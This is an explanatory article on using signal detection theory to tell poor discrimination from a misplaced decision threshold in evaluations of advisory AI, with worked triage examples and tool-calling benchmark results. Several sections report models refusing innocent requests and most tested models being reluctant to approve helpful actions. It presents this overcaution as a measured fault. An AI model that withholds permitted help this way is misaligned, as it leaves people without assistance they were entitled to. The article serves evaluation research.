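# Telling poor discrimination from a misplaced threshold in evaluations of advisory AI

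## Two kinds of error behind one score

Advisory AI is software that tells a person or another program whether to act. In medical triage, which sorts patients by urgency, a chatbot reads a description of chest pain and recommends going to hospital now or waiting for an appointment. A language model with access to outside tools, such as a weather service or a customer database, decides whether it needs one to answer a question. A chatbot asked about household chemicals decides whether to decline the request. Each reply contains a yes-or-no decision, even if it runs to several paragraphs.

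An advisory AI can fail in two ways. It may be unable to tell cases apart, such as a heart attack and a pulled muscle. Or it may tell them apart well enough but recommend action too readily or too reluctantly, given the harm each kind of mistake would do. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, measures these faults separately, which is useful because they need different fixes. More training on cardiology might help a model that cannot recognise a heart attack, but it would do little for one that already ranks the heart attack as more worrying than the pulled muscle and still advises both patients to wait.

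### Four outcomes

A case is positive if the system should recommend action, such as a true emergency, a question the model cannot answer without a tool, or a request that really is dangerous. All other cases are negative. Since the system either recommends action or does not, there are four possible outcomes, each with a standard name.

| | System recommends action | System does not recommend action |
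|---|---|---|
| Positive case (a true emergency) | Hit | Miss |
| Negative case (a minor complaint) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two numbers summarise the table. The hit rate is the share of positive cases in which the system recommends action, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases in which it does. The other two cells add no information, because a system with a hit rate of 80% misses the other 20% of positive cases.

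Neither rate means much alone. A chatbot that sends every caller to hospital has a hit rate of 100%, and it would score perfectly on an evaluation that contained only emergencies. A sound test therefore needs some cases where the action is warranted and some where it isn't. When2Tool, the benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), includes both by varying the difficulty of its tasks. Models can mostly solve the easy tasks unaided, so a tool call there is usually a false alarm. They almost never solve the hard tasks unaided, so a failure to call is a miss. The designers checked this grading by making models attempt every task without tools. This check matters because whether a call is right depends on what the model could have done without it, and the same task may require a call from a small model but not from a large one.

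Which of the two answers counts as the "action" is a convention that varies between papers. If declining is the action, a chatbot that refuses an innocent question about how to kill a computer process has raised a false alarm. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of when language models act, counts helping as the action, so in its terms the same refusal is a miss and the model is too conservative. Anyone comparing two papers on refusal should check which answer each one counts as the action.

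### Evidence and a movable threshold

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain why errors happen using glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. In their invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes have pressures between 10 and 50. A plot of how often each pressure occurs in each group has two humps, with healthy eyes to the left and diseased eyes to the right, overlapping between 10 and 40. A reading of 45 can come only from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 can come from either kind, and interpreting that number more carefully won't show which.

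To decide consistently, the doctor has to choose a cutoff, say 30, and treat every eye at or above it as diseased. This cutoff is the threshold (signal detection theory calls it the criterion). The hit rate is the share of the diseased hump to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the healthy hump to the right of it. Within the overlap, moving the threshold always changes both rates in the same direction. Lowering it to 20 catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones, and raising it to 35 does the reverse.

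Discrimination is how well the evidence separates sick people from healthy people, and moving the threshold doesn't change it. To catch more disease without alarming more healthy people, the doctor needs better evidence, such as a second measurement that reduces the overlap between the two groups.

Swets and colleagues note that a clinic could also make more positive decisions by picking extra patients at random, which would raise both rates. This would be wasteful, because many of those patients would have low pressures. Lowering the threshold instead adds the patients with the next-highest pressures first.

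In a language model, "evidence" means whatever in the computation tips the output towards recommending action, and an evaluator usually has to infer its properties from the recommendations. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which applies signal detection theory to models answering factual questions, calls the mapping "functional, not literal", meaning that it splits performance into parts without claiming to describe how the model works inside. That limited claim seems right. On this reading, the fixed cutoff is also an idealisation. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random and can give different advice on the same case, which in the theory has the same effect as noisier evidence.

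### From radar to the clinic

Signal detection theory comes from radar, where an operator has to decide whether a blip is an aircraft or random electrical noise. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* connects the idea to the detection of enemy aircraft in the Second World War, while Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, credits the theory to radar researchers of the early 1950s. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published a full mathematical treatment in 1954. In the same year, Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied the theory to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Psychologists in that field had long faced the problem that, of two listeners with equally good hearing, one may report many more faint tones simply because that listener is more willing to say yes. David Green and Swets published the standard text,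 *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966.

Swets later applied the method to medical diagnosis, where the same difficulty has higher stakes. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of two doctors who differ in how readily they diagnose cancer. This difference alone does not make one of them better at reading scans. According to Swets and colleagues, by 2000 more than 700 medical articles a year listed the ROC curve, the theory's central graph, as a keyword.

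Applying signal detection theory to medicine can cause confusion because "sensitivity" means different things in the two fields. In medicine, it means the hit rate, which is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. (Its partner, "specificity", is one minus the false-alarm rate.) In signal detection theory, it means discrimination, and Dong and colleagues and Cacioli both use it that way. A chatbot that sends every caller to hospital has a sensitivity of 100% in the medical sense and zero in the signal detection sense. Medical and machine-learning studies of chatbots now cite the same ideas under the same word, so the terms "hit rate" and "discrimination" are clearer.

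### Equal scores, opposite faults

Most evaluations of advisory AI report a single accuracy figure. A pair of models tested on tool use shows what this can hide.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,652 test questions about when a model should use a tool. For each question, the model can call a tool, ask the user for a missing detail, admit that it cannot answer, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong because every question needs outside information, which the model would have to make up. A tool call is right for 1,295 of the questions. It is wrong for the other 2,357, either because the user has left out a required detail (1,062) or because none of the available tools fits the request (1,295). Many of the mismatches between tool and request are deliberately close. In one example, the user wants grades, and the model has access to a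 database of student records that does not hold them.

Dong and colleagues reduced this to the single decision of whether to call a tool, and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model gets right. The averaging prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. About 65% of these questions are negative, so a model that never called a tool would make the right decision on that share of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

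Two small open models, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 on this measure, but they make different errors. Gemma-2-9b seldom calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most questions, including many where it should not. The rates below are calculated from the balanced accuracies and threshold measures that Dong and colleagues report.

| Model | Calls the tool when it should | Calls the tool when it should not | Balanced accuracy |
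|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-9b | about 40% | about 10% | 0.65 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | about 86% | about 58% | 0.64 |

Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini separate positive from negative questions about equally well, though neither very well. Their thresholds differ much more. On this benchmark, gemma-2-9b should label more questions positive and Phi-3.5-mini should label fewer.

A developer who saw only the two scores could easily choose the wrong fix. Ross and colleagues found that most of the models they tested called tools too readily, and attributed this to public training data with many examples of calling tools and few of holding back. The natural response is to train on more examples of holding back. That is sensible for Phi-3.5-mini, but it could well make gemma-2-9b's advice worse, because that model already misses about three-fifths of the questions that need a tool.

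At the rates above, ordinary accuracy is roughly 72% for gemma-2-9b and 58% for Phi-3.5-mini. This gap is an artefact of the question mix. When2Call contains nearly twice as many negative questions as positive ones, which favours a model that leans towards negative decisions. If the proportions were swapped, gemma-2-9b would score about 58% and Phi-3.5-mini about 70%, with no change in how either model behaves.

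### Calibration is something else again

Some systems state a probability ("there is a 30% chance that this is an emergency"), so they can also be assessed for calibration, which people often confuse with the other two properties. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance turn out to be emergencies.

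A perfectly calibrated system can still be unable to tell cases apart. Suppose 10 of every 100 callers to a telephone line have an emergency. A chatbot that tells every caller "10%" is perfectly calibrated, but it has zero discrimination and is useless, because it gives the same number to a caller with a heart attack and a caller with a pulled muscle. A chatbot that says "4%" to every caller with an emergency and "2%" to everyone else has perfect discrimination, even though its probabilities are badly wrong. With a threshold of 3% it would make no errors, but with a threshold of 50% it would send nobody to hospital.

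Cacioli makes the same point about expected calibration error, the usual measure of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Cacioli concludes that a model that cannot discriminate needs better training data or a better architecture, while one that discriminates well but states its confidence badly needs only recalibration, an adjustment of the numbers it reports.

Cacioli's experiment is less convincing than the logic it illustrates. On trivia questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a lower calibration error than Mistral-7B-Instruct (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral scored higher on a signal detection theory estimate of how well each model separated its own right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli acknowledges that Mistral's estimate depends heavily on how the confidence scores are grouped. A simpler measure from the same experiment is the chance that a randomly chosen right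 answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and here Llama did better (0.77 against 0.71). It is therefore unclear which model discriminates better. Arithmetic like that in the telephone line example is enough to justify keeping calibration and discrimination apart, without the experiment.

Even a system with good discrimination and trustworthy probabilities cannot give advice until someone chooses the probability at which to act. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammography. Suppose a radiologist orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer is at least 5%, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. Out of every 100 women with cancer, 15 more would get further tests, and out of every 100 women without it, 30 more would. Which threshold is better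 depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a needless alarm. Balanced accuracy would fall from 0.80 to about 0.73, although the radiologist reads the images as well as before.

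## Measuring discrimination and threshold from hits and false alarms

An evaluator who knows only a system's hit rate and false-alarm rate can estimate its discrimination and threshold separately, but must assume how the evidence is distributed. The standard assumption is that the evidence follows two equally wide normal (Gaussian) curves, one for negative cases and one for positive cases. Under this equal-variance Gaussian model, the two rates convert into d′ ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination, and c, which measures the threshold.

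### From two rates to d′ and c

Evidence has no natural unit, so we choose a scale on which the average negative case is at 0 and both curves have a standard deviation, a measure of width, of 1. The average positive case is then at d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The system recommends action whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, t.

The derivation needs one function, z, which converts a share into a position on a normal curve centred on 0. The value z(p) is the position that has a share p of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of its centre, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Most spreadsheets can compute it. Writing H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the steps are:

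1. The false-alarm rate is the share of the negative curve to the right of t. The curve is symmetrical, so the same share lies to the left of −t, and z(FA) = −t.
2. The positive curve has the same shape but its centre is at d′, so z(H) = d′ − t.
3. Subtracting the first result from the second removes t and leaves d′ = z(H) − z(FA).
4. The midpoint between the two averages is d′/2, and c is the distance from there to the threshold, t − d′/2. Substituting from steps 1 and 3 gives c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

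The two curves cross at the midpoint, so evidence of that strength is equally common in positive and negative cases. A positive c means the system requires stronger evidence than this before it recommends action, and a negative c means it recommends action on weaker evidence.

In an example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), the average positive case is at 2 and the threshold is at 0.5, which produces a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The corresponding z values are 1.5 and −0.5. Their difference gives the d′ of 2. Minus half their sum gives a c of −0.5, which matches the threshold's position half a standard deviation below 1, the midpoint between the average negative and positive cases.

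A d′ of 0 means the curves coincide and the system cannot tell the cases apart. With the threshold at the midpoint, a d′ of 1 gives a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. A d′ of 2 gives 84% and 16%, and a d′ of 3 gives 93% and 7%.

### Three advisers with the same score

Suppose three invented triage advisers read the same set of cases, and each ends up with a balanced accuracy of 0.775.

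| Adviser | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.775 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.775 | 1.90 | +0.70 |
| C | 0.775 | 0.225 | 0.775 | 1.51 | 0 |

For adviser A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253. The difference between them, d′, is 1.90, and minus half their sum, c, is −0.70. Adviser B's z-scores are 0.253 for hits and −1.645 for false alarms, so its d′ is also 1.90 but its c is +0.70.

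A sends 40% of people with minor complaints to hospital, while B leaves 40% of emergencies at home. If their developers moved both thresholds to the midpoint, raising A's and lowering B's, each system would have a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. Their balanced accuracy would rise to 0.83 without either system getting better at distinguishing emergencies from minor complaints.

Adviser C is already at the midpoint, which is where balanced accuracy peaks under this model, so any move of its threshold would lower its score. To reach 0.83 it needs evidence that separates the cases better. (Balanced accuracy treats a given percentage of missed emergencies as no worse than the same percentage of false alarms. A hospital that dreads missed emergencies might be quite happy with A's threshold, and would then want to move C's as well.)

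Confusing poor discrimination with a misplaced threshold can lead to the wrong remedy outside AI too. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they have become less willing to reject an item, rather than because fatigue has made them worse at spotting defects. Remedies aimed at their willingness to reject items would fail if their ability to spot defects had declined.

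The two small models compared earlier on the tool-use benchmark When2Call are a real, messier version of A and B. Dong and colleagues report a c of +0.76 for gemma-2-9b, which seldom calls the tool, and −0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini, which calls it too often. Combined with their balanced accuracies, these figures imply a d′ of about 1.0 for gemma-2-9b and 0.9 for Phi-3.5-mini. If the Gaussian model holds, moving both thresholds to the midpoint would raise balanced accuracy from roughly 0.65 to 0.70 for gemma-2-9b and from 0.64 to 0.67 for Phi-3.5-mini. The gain is worthwhile, but both models would still get about three in ten decisions wrong, so they have poor discrimination as well as a misplaced threshold.

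### β, an older measure of the threshold

Much of the older literature describes the threshold by β (beta) instead of c. β compares the heights of the two curves at the threshold, so it states how many times more probable evidence of exactly that strength is in a positive case than in a negative one. The height of a normal curve at t is proportional to e^(−(t − m)²/2), where m is its centre. Dividing the height of the positive curve (m = d′) by the height of the negative curve (m = 0) gives e^(d′(t − d′/2)). The bracket t − d′/2 is c, and so the natural logarithm of β is simply

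ln β = c · d′.

Adviser A has a β of 0.27, B has 3.75 and C has 1. B recommends hospital only when the evidence is at least 3.75 times as probable in an emergency as in a minor complaint. A recommends it even when the evidence is nearly 3.75 times as probable in a minor complaint as in an emergency.

A and B are equally biased in opposite directions, but B's 3.75 looks much further from the neutral value of 1 than A's 0.27. In *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, Kornbrot (2005) recommends the logarithm for this reason. The logarithms are −1.32 for A and +1.32 for B.

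Another problem is that ln β changes with discrimination even when c stays the same. Suppose an adviser ignores the symptoms and sends a random 10% of callers to hospital. Its d′ is 0, so its ln β is also 0, which would suggest a neutral adviser. Its c is +1.28, which correctly shows that it seldom recommends action. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c, partly because changes in d′ do not affect it. They also warn that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, so that a negative value means reluctance to recommend action. Kornbrot's ln β likewise has the opposite sign to theirs. Working out one example by hand shows whether two papers use the same signs.

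### Perfect records and small samples

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. An adviser that catches all 20 emergencies in a test has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Its true hit rate is probably a little lower, and 20 cases were too few to reveal a miss.

Evaluators usually apply one of two corrections. The log-linear rule adjusts every result, adding 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 each to the numbers of positive and negative cases. Twenty hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The 1/(2N) rule changes only rates of 0 or 1, by half a case, so 20 out of 20 becomes 19.5 out of 20, or 97.5%.

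Either way, the number of test cases now limits the score. An adviser with a perfect record on 1,000 emergencies gets a z(H) of 3.3, and one with a perfect record on 20 gets 2.0, even if the two are equally good. Miller (1996) calculates in *The sampling distribution of d′* that with eight positive and eight negative cases, the highest possible d′ is 3.1 when perfect and empty counts are adjusted by half a case.

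*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules by simulating observers whose true d′ was known, with 10,000 experiments for each setting. The log-linear rule was closer to the true d′ on average, and its errors were always underestimates. The 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate d′.

He also simulated an observer with a true d′ of 1 but a threshold so low that it raised a false alarm in 95% of negative cases. Under the 1/(2N) rule, its average estimated d′ was only 0.56 in experiments of 100 trials, rising to 0.95 with 400 trials. From the 100-trial average, an evaluator would have blamed the observer's discrimination, even though much of the shortfall came from the correction and the extreme threshold that made it necessary.

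*Methods to estimate the variance of some indices* (Suero, Privado and Botella, 2017) kept the 1/(2N) correction despite these simulations, citing Kadlec's objection that Hautus had simulated unrealistically low thresholds. That objection may be fair for people in a laboratory, but language models do show such low thresholds. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered Yes to practically every question. A later comparison of corrections, *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task*, favours a "1/N" rule and an adaptive form of the log-linear rule. For an evaluator comparing models, applying one rule to all of them and naming it probably matters more than picking the best rule.

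Even without perfect scores, a small number of positive cases makes both measures uncertain. Suero and colleagues set out the usual approximation for the variance of d′, the square of its standard error. With P positive cases and N negative cases, it is

H(1 − H) / [P · φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA) / [N · φ(z(FA))²],

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The variance of c is a quarter of this. The two terms add, so the smaller group of cases can dominate the total however large the other group is. In medical triage, emergencies are usually the smaller group.

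The table applies the formula to adviser A, with 1,000 negative cases throughout. The margins are for 95% confidence intervals, which would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests.

| Positive cases | Emergencies A would miss, on average | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.90 ± 0.93 | −0.70 ± 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.90 ± 0.59 | −0.70 ± 0.30 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.90 ± 0.42 | −0.70 ± 0.21 |
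| 1,000 | 50 | 1.90 ± 0.15 | −0.70 ± 0.08 |

With 20 emergencies, doubling the minor complaints to 2,000 would hardly change the first row, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the emergencies. The figures in that row are also only approximate. Miller found that the standard interval becomes accurate at about 50 to 100 trials of each kind, and for smaller tests recommends computing the interval directly from the probability of every possible result. Suero and colleagues compared several methods by simulation and also favour Miller's method. They found that the standard interval can greatly overstate the uncertainty in some conditions.

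With these margins, twenty emergencies are enough to show that A and B have different thresholds, since their values of c are 1.4 apart. Showing that A discriminates better than C takes far more, because their values of d′ differ by only 0.39. If the two advisers read separate sets of cases, each set needs about 180 emergencies before the margin on that difference is smaller than the difference itself.

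Comparing d′ between sets of cases of different sizes can also mislead, because the bias in d′ depends on the number of cases. Miller simulated studies in which two groups of people had the same true d′ of 2.56, but one group's scores came from 20 trials of each kind and the other's from 80. The group with fewer trials scored significantly higher in 8.8% of the studies, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. An evaluator who compares an adviser's d′ on a rare disease with its d′ on a common one faces the same problem.

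The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and many evaluations of language models break this assumption. If a designer writes ten patient stories and makes 20 versions of each by changing the patient's age or sex, the test has 200 cases but only ten separate medical problems. The remedy is to resample whole stories when estimating the uncertainty. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, repeatedly redraws entire groups of texts that share a source. Dong and colleagues do the same with groups of questions that describe the same situation.

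### What one operating point leaves untested

These calculations all assume that the two curves are equally wide. A single pair of rates cannot test this assumption. The model has two unknowns, d′ and the threshold, so it can fit any two rates exactly.

If the spread of the positive cases can differ from that of the negative cases, there is a third unknown, and many combinations fit equally well. Adviser A's rates fit positive cases that average 1.90 and vary as much as the negative ones, but they fit equally well if the positive cases average 1.08 and vary half as much as the negative ones, or average 2.72 and vary one and a half times as much.

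If the widths do differ, d′ changes when only the threshold moves. Stanislaw and Todorov show this with invented data from one person who rates 75 trials on a six-point scale. The scale can be split into "yes" and "no" at five points, and each split gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. From the lowest threshold to the highest, d′ is 1.86, 1.56, 0.96, 0.84 and 1.70, although the ratings never change. The first and last values are less reliable because they depend on corrected rates, but the middle three still range from 0.84 to 1.56.

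Dong and colleagues lowered the threshold of the language model Qwen3-8B on QuestBench, which tests whether a model knows that it has enough information to solve a problem. The model's d′ rose by 0.72, while a measure that does not depend on the threshold barely changed. Anyone looking only at d′ would have concluded that the model had become better at discriminating.

A and B have very different thresholds, so their matching values of 1.90 are weaker evidence that they discriminate equally well than they would be if the thresholds were similar. The assumption of equal widths can be tested when a system gives graded answers, such as confidence ratings. Cacioli uses such answers from language models to fit a version of the theory with unequal widths.

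### Why c depends on the choice of cases

A more serious limitation of the measure c is that it depends on which cases the designers put in the test, because it gives the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the test's average negative and average positive cases.

Suppose an adviser recommends going to hospital whenever the evidence exceeds 1.5 on a fixed scale of urgency, and never changes. Three teams test it with different cases.

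| Test | Average negative case | Average positive case | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor complaints and obvious emergencies | 0 | 3 | 93% | 7% | 0 |
| Minor complaints that resemble emergencies, and obvious emergencies | 1 | 3 | 93% | 31% | −0.5 |
| Minor complaints and emergencies with mild symptoms | 0 | 2 | 69% | 7% | +0.5 |

The team with a midpoint of 1.5 would call the adviser neutral, the team with a midpoint of 2 would call it too ready to act, and the team with a midpoint of 1 would call it too reluctant. All three have calculated c correctly, and they disagree because their midpoints differ.

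This comes from the kinds of cases, not their proportions. Doubling the number of emergencies of the same kind would leave both rates, and therefore c, unchanged. Comparing c is fair between models evaluated on the same test, as with gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call. Comparing a model's c on When2Call with its c on a medical test gives little evidence of whether it is more cautious in medicine.

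The measured threshold, c, also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, on When2Call. When JEV judged only whether calling the tool was right, its c was −1.15, which looks like a strong readiness to act. When it could choose between calling the tool, asking the user a question and declining, c was +0.02. Given the option to ask, JEV mostly chose it for the questions in which the user had left out a required detail.

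### A test with a fixed boundary

To compare thresholds on a common scale, an evaluator needs to know how strong the evidence is in each case, independently of any model's answers. Dong and colleagues built the FLIPACT test, released in October 2026, for this purpose. Each question describes a physical situation that needs to return to normal, names a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule computes both the right answer and the strength of the evidence for it.

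The rule places each situation on a scale with the normal state at 0. A very dry room is at −2 and a dangerously wet one at +3. Each tool moves the state up or down by one, two or three steps. The evidence score is the distance from normal before using the tool minus the distance afterwards, or ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|, where v is the state before using the tool, δ is the direction of the tool's effect (+1 or −1) and μ is its size. The right answer is Yes if the score is above zero, because the tool then brings the state closer to normal.

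Many of the questions come in sets of four, which Dong and colleagues call quads. Each quad crosses two tools with two states.

| | Very dry room (−2) | Dangerously wet room (+3) |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (adds 2) | Yes, score +2 | No, score −2 |
| Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) | No, score −3 | Yes, score +3 |

All four cells require the same knowledge of what each tool does and what each room needs. Whether a given tool helps depends only on the state of the room. A model that has learned what a humidifier is for but doesn't use the room's state will give the same answer in both rooms and get one wrong. The main test has 1,880 questions, of which half have the answer Yes and 840 belong to complete quads.

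Language models help build the test only by labelling and screening the tools, but wrong labels could still produce wrong scores. A model that had not helped with the labelling agreed with the labels on the size of the effect for two-thirds of a sample of tools, and differed by one step for the rest. Dong and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors at about that rate. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their measured thresholds moved slightly towards acting, so labelling errors of this kind cannot explain why most models were reluctant. Nobody gave the test to people, so it is unknown how a sensible person would score.

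For each model, Dong and colleagues fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of Yes answers at each evidence score:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ))).

The slope, a, measures discrimination. The steeper the curve, the more sharply the model's answers change as the evidence improves. The crossing point, τ (tau), measures the threshold and is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. If τ is above zero, the model needs stronger evidence than the rule requires before it says Yes.

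Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-27B are similar in size and discriminate about equally well, with slopes of 0.58 and 0.57, but their thresholds differ, with crossing points of +0.14 and +2.68. When the evidence score is +2, the fitted curves give a 75% chance that Qwen3-32B approves the tool and a 40% chance that Qwen3.5-27B does. At −2, where the tool does harm, the chances are 22% and 6%.

### Discrimination and reluctance in 44 models

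Dong and colleagues fitted 44 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Within a model family, discrimination generally rises with size. In the Qwen3 family, the slope rises from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The exception is Qwen3.5, which peaks at 9 billion. Twelve models have slopes below 0.30, and some of these answer Yes to nearly everything while others rarely do, so caution does not indicate good discrimination.

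The slope seems to measure something beyond household physics. Across 18 models with reliable estimates, it correlates with d′ on three other tests of when to act: When2Call, QuestBench and BFCL, which checks whether a model calls a listed function when one fits the request. The correlations are between 0.67 and 0.70. The slope does not correlate with d′ on When2Tool.

Most models are reluctant. Dong and colleagues tested models without written-out reasoning and found a crossing point above zero in 18 of the 21 for which they could estimate it well. When they replaced "a wise choice" with phrases such as "appropriate" or "the right tool", the crossing point was still positive in at least 15 of 16 models for each phrase, so the result does not depend on one cautious-sounding word.

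Size does not determine the threshold. Mistral AI's Mistral-Small-24B and a later release of the same size, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, fall on opposite sides of zero, at +2.18 and −1.10. Their published accuracies imply that the older release approved about 44% of helpful actions and 22% of unhelpful ones, and the newer release about 76% and 48%. A customer who upgraded would see overall accuracy rise only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.64, but the new model would approve far more actions, both helpful and unhelpful.

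Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering can also move the threshold. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B's crossing point fell from +2.67 to +1.57, while its slope barely changed. In the smallest models (4 billion parameters or fewer), reasoning improved discrimination instead. A diagnosis made in one mode may therefore not hold in the other.

The models did not use the graded scale as the logistic curve assumes, so the crossing point should be interpreted with care. In the median model, the share of Yes answers was between 13% and 17% for all negative scores, 40% at zero, and between 43% and 52% for all positive scores. Their answers depended on whether a tool would help, but not on how much. The models also accepted tools that overshoot slightly, such as an ice bath for someone who is only a little too hot, about as often as tools that work. Every question with a score of zero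 involves an overshoot of this kind, so the test cannot show whether the models' boundary or the rule's is in an odd place.

In nine of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached 50% at any score. For these models, the crossing point is where the fitted curve reaches 50% rather than where the answers changed, so Dong and colleagues rely only on its sign and on the order of the models. They also found that τ is almost exactly a linear function of c divided by d′, calculated from ordinary hit and false-alarm rates on the same questions. The graded scores therefore appear to add little to the measurement. FLIPACT mainly offers a set of shared questions whose right answers do not depend on anyone's judgement of each case.

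### A preference for the word "No"

A model that often answers No may require strong evidence before acting, or it may be biased towards the word "No". These look the same if the question is worded only one way. Dong and colleagues separated them by reversing the question, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that No means the model approves of using the tool. A model that requires strong evidence should then become more inclined to say Yes, while one biased towards the word will keep saying No.

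The crossing point is written as τ_d + b under the original wording and τ_d − b under the reversed wording. The average of the two is τ_d, the threshold on the evidence, and half their difference is b, the preference for "No".

For Qwen3.5-27B, which looked much more reluctant than Qwen3-32B, τ_d is −0.17 and b is +3.24. Its reluctance almost disappears once the preference for a word is removed. The same is true of Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4-32B. With few exceptions, these four models said Yes to at most about a quarter of the questions, whichever way the question was asked. A developer who lowered their thresholds to make them bolder would be correcting for a word preference that might not appear when the model writes a full reply.

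The other 12 models tested stayed reluctant after this adjustment. For gemma-2-9b, τ_d is +4.55 and b is −0.90, so its reluctance concerns the action rather than the word "No". JEV, which has no answer word to prefer, also has a positive crossing point, at +1.35. JEV is only one model, but it shows that reluctance can arise without a preference for "No".

Other features of a prompt can have similar effects. In *Represented but misread*, models' answers to two-option questions often depended on which option the prompt listed first. The study averages over both orders before calculating c, and notes that the result is not the threshold of any single prompt. If an evaluation uses only one wording and one order, its results reflect the prompt as well as the model.

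### Thresholds on other tests

A model's crossing point on FLIPACT does not consistently predict its c on other benchmarks, as it should if each model had a general level of caution. Across the same 18 models, the correlation is −0.01 on When2Call, −0.02 on QuestBench and +0.19 on When2Tool. It is +0.51 on BFCL, but falls to +0.21 without the three models with the lowest crossing points. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, is reluctant on FLIPACT, at +1.85, yet calls tools too readily on When2Call.

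Several explanations are possible, and Dong and colleagues leave the question open. A correlation is hard to find among only eighteen models with fairly similar thresholds. The tests also ask for answers in different formats, which shifts c. Another possibility is that a model has no general level of caution, only habits that vary from task to task. However, deliberately shifting a model's FLIPACT threshold also shifts its c on other tests, which suggests that the tasks share some mechanism even though the starting points differ.

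Under all three explanations, a score that indicates reluctance on humidifiers and ice baths does not justify making a medical chatbot readier to send people to hospital. To decide the direction of any correction, developers need results from cases like those the system will face, with the wording and answer choices its users will get.

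## ROC curves and the graded answers they need

The same hit rate and false-alarm rate can result from many combinations of discrimination and threshold. A graded score, meaning any output that ranks cases by strength of evidence, removes much of this ambiguity. An evaluator can apply every threshold to the same scores and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar receivers.

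### Building a curve from nine cases

Suppose a triage system scores nine callers from 0 to 1. The four with emergencies score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The five with minor complaints score 0.6, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the threshold is above 0.9, the system sends nobody to hospital. As the threshold falls past each score, the system sends one more caller. Each caller with an emergency adds 0.25 to the hit rate, and each caller with a minor complaint adds 0.2 to the false-alarm rate.

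| Threshold | Emergencies sent | Minor complaints sent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.38 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve runs from the bottom left of the graph, where the system sends nobody, to the top right, where it sends everybody. If the system cannot tell the cases apart, the curve is a diagonal line, because both rates rise together. A perfect system's curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

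The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The four emergencies and five minor complaints make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The emergencies at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all five minor complaints, the one at 0.4 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. That makes 17 pairs out of 20, for an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

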